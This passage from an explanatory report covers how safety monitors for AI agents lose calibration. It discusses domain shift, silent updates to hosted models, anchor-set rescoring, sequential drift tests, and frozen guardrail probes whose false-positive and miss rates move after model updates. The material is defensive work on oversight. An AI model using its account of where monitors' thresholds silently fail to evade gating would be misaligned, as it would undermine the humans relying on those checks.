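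Simple maps had an advantage, but the number of parameters doesn't fully explain it. Temperature scaling beat Platt scaling with one parameter fewer, yet isotonic regression, the most flexible of the maps, did slightly better than Platt scaling on average. The information a map retains from its calibration set seems to matter more. An intercept reflects the old base rate, and the weights of a 48-feature calibrator also reflect how each feature was related to success in the old domain. Such a calibrator can therefore rank cases poorly in a new domain, whereas a strictly increasing map of one score preserves that score's ranking and can only become miscalibrated.

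Fitting on several domains helped most for the calibrator with many features. Its ECE on GAIA fell from about 0.26 to 0.12 when it was fitted on the seven benchmarks instead of a single type of question. For the judges, pooling domains improved the average result of temperature scaling only a little and made slightly more transfers worse.

A threshold can also survive a shift if its error rate in the old domain was well below the limit. Of the thresholds compared earlier for a 5% limit, the Neyman–Pearson one had an average miss rate of 2.0%, which could more than double before it passed the limit. The conformal one averaged 5.0%, so any increase would have put it over. A shift that tripled the miss rate, as happened to Llama Guard 3, would have put both over the limit.

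A transferred threshold that is stricter than its error limit requires stops cases needlessly, and at the extreme it lets nothing through. Salem and colleagues, whose thresholds for multiple-choice questions appeared earlier, carried a threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC, a set of school science questions, and two of the three models then answered nothing. A threshold that blocks every answer can't exceed any limit on wrong answers. *CARE*, for example, found that 19 of 20 transferred thresholds stayed within target, but to judge that result an operator also needs to know how many cases the thresholds let through.

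In Xiao's experiment, the limit was three alerts on the calibration data, and the threshold produced none. But it was directly above the highest calibration scores, so new templates needed to raise the scores only slightly to cross it. A low alert rate on the calibration data therefore doesn't show that a threshold has slack. A better measure of slack would be the distance between the threshold and the bulk of the scores, together with how much the scores vary from one template or tool to the next.

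### Recovery from a few labels in the new domain

In the judge study, 16 labels from the new domain were enough for the best result, and this also held for answers from another model. Temperature scaling on those labels lowered the Brier score by 0.155 and made only 5% of transfers worse. In the mathematics study, isotonic regression needed about 50 labels for a substantial improvement. In the earlier test, Llama Guard also improved more with 100 cases from its target benchmark than with a temperature fitted on other data.

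However, these domains had many examples of both outcomes. Ma and colleagues found that harder problems needed fewer labels, because a small random sample contained plenty of confident mistakes. On easy problems, most of the sample was correct, so the overconfidence was hard to see. Harmful actions are even rarer, as the table shows for the office's base rate of 1%.

| Random labels from the new domain | Chance that none is harmful | Average number harmful |
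|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 |

Ma and colleagues suggest including more errors among the calibration cases. An office could do this with the weighted audits described earlier, but harmful actions with low scores would still be rare in the sample.

A new calibration map can't fix every transfer failure. *RAGScope*, a classifier for systems that answer from retrieved documents, had an AUROC of 0.879 when the training and test cases were random splits of the same data. On a source left out of training, its AUROC was 0.218, which is worse than chance, so a threshold on the score would mostly stop the wrong cases. Adding 50 to 200 labels from the new source only partly helped.

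The false-positive rate is the easiest thing to restore. By the earlier count, 59 independent harmless actions from the new domain are enough to keep it under 5% if the threshold is set just above their highest score. If those scores are high, as they were for the quoted emails, the threshold rises too and more harmful actions get through. Measuring how many requires harmful cases from the new domain. Until the office has enough of them, it can keep using the old score to order the clerk's queue, after checking on the labelled cases that the order is still useful.

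## How often do hosted models change without notice, and how can a user tell?

So far the scoring model has stayed the same while the agent's work changed. But most operators rent a model hosted by a provider, who can change it at any time. A silent update is a change the provider doesn't announce. In the largest monitoring study, researchers detected about one change per hosted model every 14 months, with wide differences between providers.

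### Aliases, snapshots and retirements

A provider can offer a model as a snapshot, which is one fixed version such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, or through an alias, which is a name that the provider points at a version of its choice. According to a July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI pointed the alias at another model, the office's gate would start receiving that model's scores without any change to the office's software. The new scores could differ in scale, ranking or both.

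Users can't reliably tell whether a model is fixed by checking its name for a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot with fixed weights and configuration, but claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. The table compares Anthropic's current rules with those on Google's list of Gemini models and OpenAI's retirement page.

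| Provider | Fixed names | Moving names | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | every model ID | short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | a separate schedule for each ID |
| Google | "stable" names, which "usually don't change" | "latest" names, with two weeks' notice by email | at least two weeks for preview models |
| OpenAI | dated snapshots | names such as gpt-5.6 | six months for general models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews |

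In the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a developer quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs. Not every model has a pinned version, though. In *Feature Request*, another thread there, researchers asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of a chat model available only under a name that can point to different versions over time. OpenAI also sometimes announces an update but keeps the model's name, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

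Retirement is easier to notice because the old model stops responding. A request for a retired Gemini model typically returns an error, according to Google's *model versions*. The gate's software must then stop the action, because substituting zero for the missing score would let every action run. The replacement model needs its own calibration map and threshold, and there may be less time to fit them than the general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, which gave users three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models.

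### Changes to the serving software

A snapshot can give different scores even if its weights never change. Anthropic warns that its updates to the software around a model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Some differences have been larger. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong servers. A fault like this can be hard to see in an average. If 16% of the office's scores rose by 0.10 and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.016, but about one action in six would have a clearly wrong score.

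Evidence for silent updates is often weaker than it looks. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they describe this as drift without a version change. But that study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. In their own tests, Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every check one day and fail one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure could also have been ordinary randomness, and they acknowledge that a user usually can't tell the two apart.

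### The Perspective API

The best-documented silent updates are those to the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score how toxic a text is, from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly but gave users no way to keep an old version and no list of changes. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

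Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, which its creators had picked using the API's scores. The published scores date from 2020 or earlier, and the new ones from February 2023.

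| Toxicity score | Sentences, published scores | Sentences, rescored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The dataset splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

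The changes also reordered HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers. It reported how often each of 37 language models produced toxic text when continuing 1,000 of these prompts. The researchers had scored each model's outputs once, when the model joined the benchmark. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs. Thirteen models got a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its measured share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

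Researchers who compared a new method with published results ran the same risk. UDDIA is a method for making a model's output less toxic. Its average highest score among 25 outputs per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when its outputs were rescored only months after publication. Anyone who scored a new method then and compared it with UDDIA's published number would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from a change in the API.

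According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare a successor with it on the same texts.

Hartmann and colleagues see the same risk in OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores text and images for thirteen kinds of harm under a single name, omni-moderation-latest, even as the model behind it changes. OpenAI warns users about this in its moderation guide, which as of August 2026 still stated that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI can adjust the threshold behind the service's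 yes-or-no flag when it changes the model, but operators who set their own thresholds on the scores have to notice the change and adjust them. This also affects agents, because the service can now score the arguments and outputs of tool calls. In the guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block, and to check whether the service has returned an error in place of a score.

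### One token an hour from 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in hosted models by asking each one for a single token (a word or piece of a word). A language model assigns a probability to every token it knows before picking the next one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. These log-probabilities contain much more information about the model than the chosen token does, so the researchers could send a very short request, just the letter "x".

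The log-probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because the servers process requests in batches with other users' traffic and on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages over two groups of N responses, one earlier and one later:

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen in either group, and a₁(t) and a₂(t) are the average log-probabilities of token t in the two groups. If a response omits a token that others include, the researchers give that token the lowest log-probability in that response. Suppose "Hello" averages −0.50 in the first group and −0.80 in the second, and "Hi" averages −1.20 and −1.00. Then S is (0.30 + 0.20)/2, or 0.25.

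To check whether an S of 0.25 is unusual, the test repeatedly shuffles all 2N responses into two random groups and recalculates S. If the shuffled groups rarely give an S of 0.25 or more, the two original groups probably come from different models or different serving software.

Chauvin and colleagues checked the method on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by training it further, removing weights or adding noise. In the table, AUROC measures how well each test separates the altered versions from the original model. The third column gives the smallest share of removed weights at which the test reliably reached an AUROC of 0.9. The cost is for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

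| Test | AUROC | Weights removed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The overall AUROCs of the first two tests have overlapping confidence intervals, so the clear advantages of log-probabilities are their lower cost and their sensitivity to changes as small as a single step of ordinary further training. All three tests performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of training that changes the weights much less.

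The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, hourly for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
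| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **37** | **0.86** | **189** | **42.8** |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve. Choosing an open model therefore doesn't guarantee a stable score unless the operator also hosts it. The absence of recorded changes at OpenAI is good evidence that its endpoints changed less often than most, but not that they never change. If changes come at random at a steady rate, seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 28 months.

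The total is also uncertain. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so they probably count twice, and the strict flagging rule would have missed small changes. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method can't tell new weights from new serving software. One flagged change at Chutes was probably only a new way of turning tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The method also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. It needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing one-token requests for its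 GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

### Rescoring an anchor set

An operator whose provider returns only scores can still check for changes by rescoring an anchor set, a fixed set of cases, usually with trusted labels, whenever the model may have changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for living benchmarks such as HELM. The organisers would rescore a control set every time a model joins and, if the results on that set had changed, rescore all the earlier models too. For a gate, the anchors would be past actions, sent each time with the same instructions and settings. Scoring them several times in an ordinary week shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

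The office should compare each action's new score with its old one. Suppose it has 200 anchors and the average score rises by 0.03. If the changes for individual actions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average change is 0.10/√200, or about 0.007, and the rise is more than four times that. If the office instead treated the old and new scores as two unrelated samples, each with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be 0.03 and the rise could easily be chance.

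Pairing also works for decisions. Suppose 15 anchors cross the threshold, 12 that the gate now stops and 3 that it now allows. If noise were equally likely to push an action either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

Comparing histograms of scores needs neither paired scores nor labels. Pozzobon and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. The distance was 0.097 for the toxicity of the prompts, almost the same as the fall in the average score from 0.29 to 0.19, so the whole distribution had shifted downwards. It was 0.189 for the API's "threat" score. But on live traffic, a changed histogram may only mean that the agent is doing different work. Even on a fixed set, two actions can swap scores without changing the histogram, which the paired comparison would catch.

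An anchor set also needs enough cases of each important kind. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each category of risk, since an overall average can hide a failure in one of them. In their small test of Claude models, database and login code stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required strictly formatted output often broke. The office therefore needs separate anchors for emails and payments.

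### Tests that allow repeated looking

Repeating a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate raises the chance of at least one false alarm. An office that tested a fresh sample every week would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year, if the tests were independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated repeated testing with language-model judges that score the quality of another model's answers. A common kind of monitor, which repeats a 5% test on recent scores each time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

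Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge hasn't changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and regularly asks the judge to rescore a random anchor. For a judge's score y and a human label h, both from 0 to 1, it calculates g = (y − h + 1)/2, which is 0.5 when the two agree. If q is the average of g over all anchors at the start, each rescored anchor multiplies the wealth by

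1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. This bet wins if the judge's scores fall, and a second one with the opposite sign wins if they rise.

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the expected wealth stays constant. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the user looks. With two bets and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, each bet's wealth has to reach 40 to raise an alarm. If the office's scores fall by 0.20, g goes from 0.50 to 0.40. With λ = 0.5, each rescored anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and the alarm comes after 76 anchors. With real, noisy scores it would usually take longer.

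Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, in 60 simulated runs each. After 300 items, the judge switched from one Gemini model to a newer one that scored up to 0.07 higher on average. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 on the summaries. Detection typically took about 500 more items, or four or five days of the office's actions. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the monitor detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When the judge had not changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset with 200 anchors, and in none with 50.

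The formula has two limitations for a gate. First, because the labels never change, they cancel out, and the test detects only a change in the judge's average score. If a new model scores harmful anchors lower and harmless ones higher by amounts that balance, the average stays the same while both error rates may rise. Running separate tests on harmful and harmless anchors would avoid this. Second, if the model's score for the same anchor varies between runs, the starting average q may be slightly wrong, and a test that runs long enough will eventually report that error as a change. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces the error.

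### Telling a changed scorer from a changed agent

If the office's gate suddenly stops 4% of actions instead of 1.8%, either the agent's proposals or the scorer may have changed. Anchors help separate the two, because the agent's behavior can't affect the score of a fixed past action. Li runs one test on the live scores and one on the anchors, and combines their alarms as follows.

| Live scores | Anchors | Verdict |
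|---|---|---|
| no alarm | no alarm | no change |
| alarm | no alarm, or one that comes more than W items later | the system changed |
| alarm or no alarm | alarm before the live one, or no more than W items after it | the judge changed |

The waiting period W is necessary because a changed judge also distorts the live scores, and the live test may trigger first. In one experiment, Li kept the same judge but told it to grade more strictly. On the assistant answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs with W = 50 and in 10 with W = 300. On the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the same increase in W reduced the errors from 5 to none. The rule also usually failed when it had too few anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored once per 20 items, it attributed a large artificial drop in the judge's scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs on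 one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other.

When both have changed, the verdict is "judge" by design, because the live scores can no longer be trusted. A problem with the agent can therefore stay hidden until the office refits its map and threshold. A verdict of "system" doesn't separate a worse agent from a new mix of work, and the test can miss a change that affects only one topic. At one anchor rescoring per five actions, the office would also pay for 2,000 scores a quarter on top of its 10,000.

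### Detected changes and the operating point

A detected change in the model's output affects the gate's error rates only if actions cross the threshold. The one-token test can detect changes too small to affect any decision, and it doesn't measure risk scores. Suppose an update adds 0.02 to all the office's scores, which the paired test would probably detect. With the threshold still at 0.60, only actions that used to score between 0.58 and 0.60 cross it. If the scores of the 400 actions in the middle group are spread evenly, that is about 27 actions, one of them harmful. The false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, and the miss rate falls from 19% to 18%. An update that only pushed scores on both sides further from 0.60 would change no decisions, but it would make the calibration map inaccurate.

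The operating point can also change without triggering an alarm. If the 200 anchors were a random sample of the office's actions, only about two would be harmful, and the miss rate could easily double unnoticed. The office can deliberately add harmful actions (at least the 59 that a 5% limit requires) and actions near the threshold, as long as it weights them as in the earlier audits.

Users also need labels to tell whether a change improved the model. The scores of about 10,000 prompts fell below the Perspective API's usual threshold between 2020 and 2023, but Pozzobon and colleagues had no new human labels for them. Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct its biases, so some of those prompts were probably false alarms that the new version fixed, while others may be toxic prompts that it now misses.

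## What does a model update do to a frozen threshold?

A model update shifts the scores but leaves a frozen threshold unchanged. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 stops 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean and stops about 4.8% of harmless actions. In an office with 9,900 harmless actions a quarter, needless stops would rise from 99 to about 475.

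A model update can change the scores without changing the AUROC. If the update turns every score s into 0.5 + 1.1s, for both harmful and harmless actions, all actions keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The table adds harmful actions whose scores had mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 before the update, and a second update that moves scores the other way.

| Score after the update | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions stopped | AUROC |
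|---|---|---|---|
| s (no change) | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 + 1.1s | 4.8% | 80% | 0.96 |
| −0.5 + 0.9s | 0.08% | 26% | 0.96 |

The shift alone would have raised the false-positive rate to 3.4% and the wider spread alone to 1.7%, compared with 4.8% for both together. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. With the same update, a threshold set to stop 5% of harmless actions would stop 15%, three times as many, while one set to stop 0.1% would stop 0.9%, nine times as many.

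### Frozen probes on updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on real updates. They used linear probes, classifiers whose score is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But a probe's weights are fitted to one version of the model, and an update changes the activations but not the probe's weights.

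Shire and Kim trained their probes to tell harmful user prompts from harmless ones, which is a different task from judging an agent's actions. They set each threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless calibration prompts, then replaced the model with its public successor, keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets. They tested 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and measured two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 cases, or "cells".

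The first phase has nine cells from seven updates. Six of them replace a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version, and the seventh replaces the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The second phase has nine updates, eight of which start from a model that already follows instructions. Shire and Kim count a threshold as failed if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

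With the 1% target, the threshold failed in 8 of the 9 first-phase cells and 3 of the 9 second-phase cells. The table shows 8 of the 18 cells.

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
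| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of instruction training | 2 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
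| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is the average of the per-split ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) The AUROC in that row fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more.

In the ten cells where the gate became stricter, it also caught more harmful prompts. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, it caught twice as many but flagged 15 times as many harmless ones. The operating point had moved along nearly the same ROC curve, and whether the new point is worse depends on how serious it is to miss a harmful prompt compared with flagging a harmless one.

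One update left the frozen threshold too permissive. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, the detection rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and the false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its old value.

The two phases don't show which kinds of update are most harmful, because they also differ in prompt format (raw text in the first, mostly chat in the second) and no written rule determined the choice of updates in the first phase. An operator with a working agent would usually replace one instruction-following model with another. Four second-phase updates are new releases of this kind. Among them, one gate became too permissive, one too strict, and two stayed within the limits. Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

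Some of the failures are borderline. In four of the ten cells that became stricter, the range across random splits included ratios below 2. The direction of failure can depend on how the probe reads the model. When Shire and Kim used only the activations at the last position of the chat format, no second-phase update made the gate too strict, and two updates newly made it too permissive. They also reselected the probe's layer for this test, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

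Little of the change comes from hardware. Running the same Mistral weights on a different type of graphics processor changed the probe's false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. After 100 steps, the figures were 1.4 and 10, so more training did not make the problem worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a short update aimed at safety can clearly raise a frozen threshold's false-positive rate far above its target.

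### Why checks based on AUROC missed the failures

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on updated models and judged them by AUROC. Duan called a probe stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, caused a fall of 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a lighter kind of training, caused one in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the variant.

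By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes was stale. A large fall in AUROC is a good reason to distrust a probe, but a stable AUROC doesn't show that its threshold still works. The median fall in AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning was 0.037 in Duan's tests but only about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and neither shows which difference explains the gap.

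After a model update, a probe can pass an AUROC test and still flag many more harmless prompts at the same threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by a stronger model. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on XSTest, the prompt set used for training, AUROC on held-out prompt types changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the activations' component along its weight vector, so changes in other directions don't affect it. Tsatsos concluded that the probes could be reused.

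Tsatsos applied the probes' default threshold, an estimated probability of one half, to harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from another benchmark. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Changing the data moved the operating point further than changing the model. On the same base models, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of harmful prompts from the other benchmark.

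Detection can also be weak despite a high AUROC before any update. In Shire and Kim's first row, the AUROC was 0.917, but detection was only 40% at a 1% false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for monitors that read models' activations. On its first two benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.957 and 0.935, but the monitors caught only 64% and 72% of their target cases at thresholds fixed in advance for 5% false alarms.

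### Explaining the change with two numbers

Shire and Kim explain most of the change in false-positive rates with the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores, as in the worked example. Their two-moment model moves every old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. It then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. Unlike the worked example, the model doesn't assume a bell curve, because it keeps the shape of the old scores.

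They registered their predictions for this model before computing any second-phase results. In 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer (90.5%), the predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Many of these rates had barely moved, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the prediction was that close in 17. A simpler version that used only the change in the mean was that close in 9 of the 22, so the spread matters too. The model needs the scores from after the update, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one.

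### A check without new labels

An operator can turn the same idea into a check that needs no new labels. It uses stored prompts already known to be harmless, which the operator scores again with the updated model. If T is the threshold and Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z, the check calculates

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

and raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is 4.8%/1%, or about 4.8, so the check would raise an alarm.

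Shire and Kim compared the check with several others on 156 combinations of first-phase cells and layers. The false-positive rate doubled or halved in about 103 of these combinations.

| Check | Failures flagged | Sound thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
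| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. Neither method is exact, partly because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts score above a 1% threshold, and chance alone typically changes that number by about three. The general test for a changed distribution found the most failures but also flagged almost half of the sound thresholds.

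The stored prompts should include harmless cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by 17%, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often as before. In an office, similar cases might be legitimate payments to new accounts.

### Re-setting the threshold

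The easiest repair is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold from the updated model's scores on the stored harmless prompts. In the worked example, the new threshold would be 0.5 + 1.1 × 2.33 = 3.06, which restores the 1% false-positive rate and the original 57% detection rate. Retraining the probe would add little, because the updates hardly changed how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the updated models, the median change in AUROC was 0.002.

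Re-setting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells, but it did not always restore detection.

| Harmful prompts caught | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40% | 71% |
| After the update, frozen threshold | 79% | 89% |
| After the update, new threshold | 35% | 63% |

In the other first-phase cells, detection with the new threshold was close to its old level or above it. The loss for Mistral hardly shows in the AUROC because the AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, while this gate works at 1%. An operator therefore also needs to rescore stored harmful cases to measure the new miss rate.

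The repair works only if there are enough stored prompts, they resemble the prompts the gate now receives, and nobody has tampered with them. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a false-positive rate p to within a relative error of r takes about 4/(r²p) harmless cases. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value therefore takes 6,400 cases, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. The office's 9,900 harmless actions would be enough to measure a 1% rate to within about a fifth of its value.

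Thresholds set on small reference sets miss their target more often. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fine-tuned models on a few examples, kept the probes, and re-set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate using 100 harmless prompts. The rate on new harmless prompts was between 4% and 9%. In a related test, overall accuracy improved in many cases but worsened in some, and a gap remained between the new thresholds and the best possible ones. One benchmark in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit by the earlier count, so the procedure set no threshold.

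Two other repairs that Shire and Kim tested were less reliable:

- They fitted a map that turns the new activations back into the old ones, a method Duan had found to repair stale probes as judged by AUROC. AUROC stayed high, but with one version of the map, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.
- They kept the flagged share of unlabelled traffic constant, as Abbasi and colleagues did for new domains. This worked when the share of harmful prompts in the traffic stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5% at the time of the update, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 of its target, and the gate missed far more harmful prompts.

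Berlin's method lets operators keep the same thresholds when the model is updated. With each new release, it fits a map from the model's scores to false-positive rates and puts the result on a fixed scale, where 0.30 always means a 1% rate and 0.50 always means 0.1%. In a test on credit-card transactions, the threshold for a 1% rate flagged 1.02% of 139,315 new legitimate transactions. However, Berlin tested a single fraud detector that did not change, so the result shows that the map can be accurate for one release, but not how much detection is preserved from one release to the next.

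### Swapping one gating model for another

Replacing a model with one from another family can move the threshold much further. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained six small models to decide when an assistant that listens to a conversation should offer the user a short hint. As in risk scoring, each model gives a score and a threshold determines whether the assistant acts, though the score measures the need for a hint rather than risk. A false alarm is an unneeded hint. About 12% of the 28,058 test moments called for a hint.

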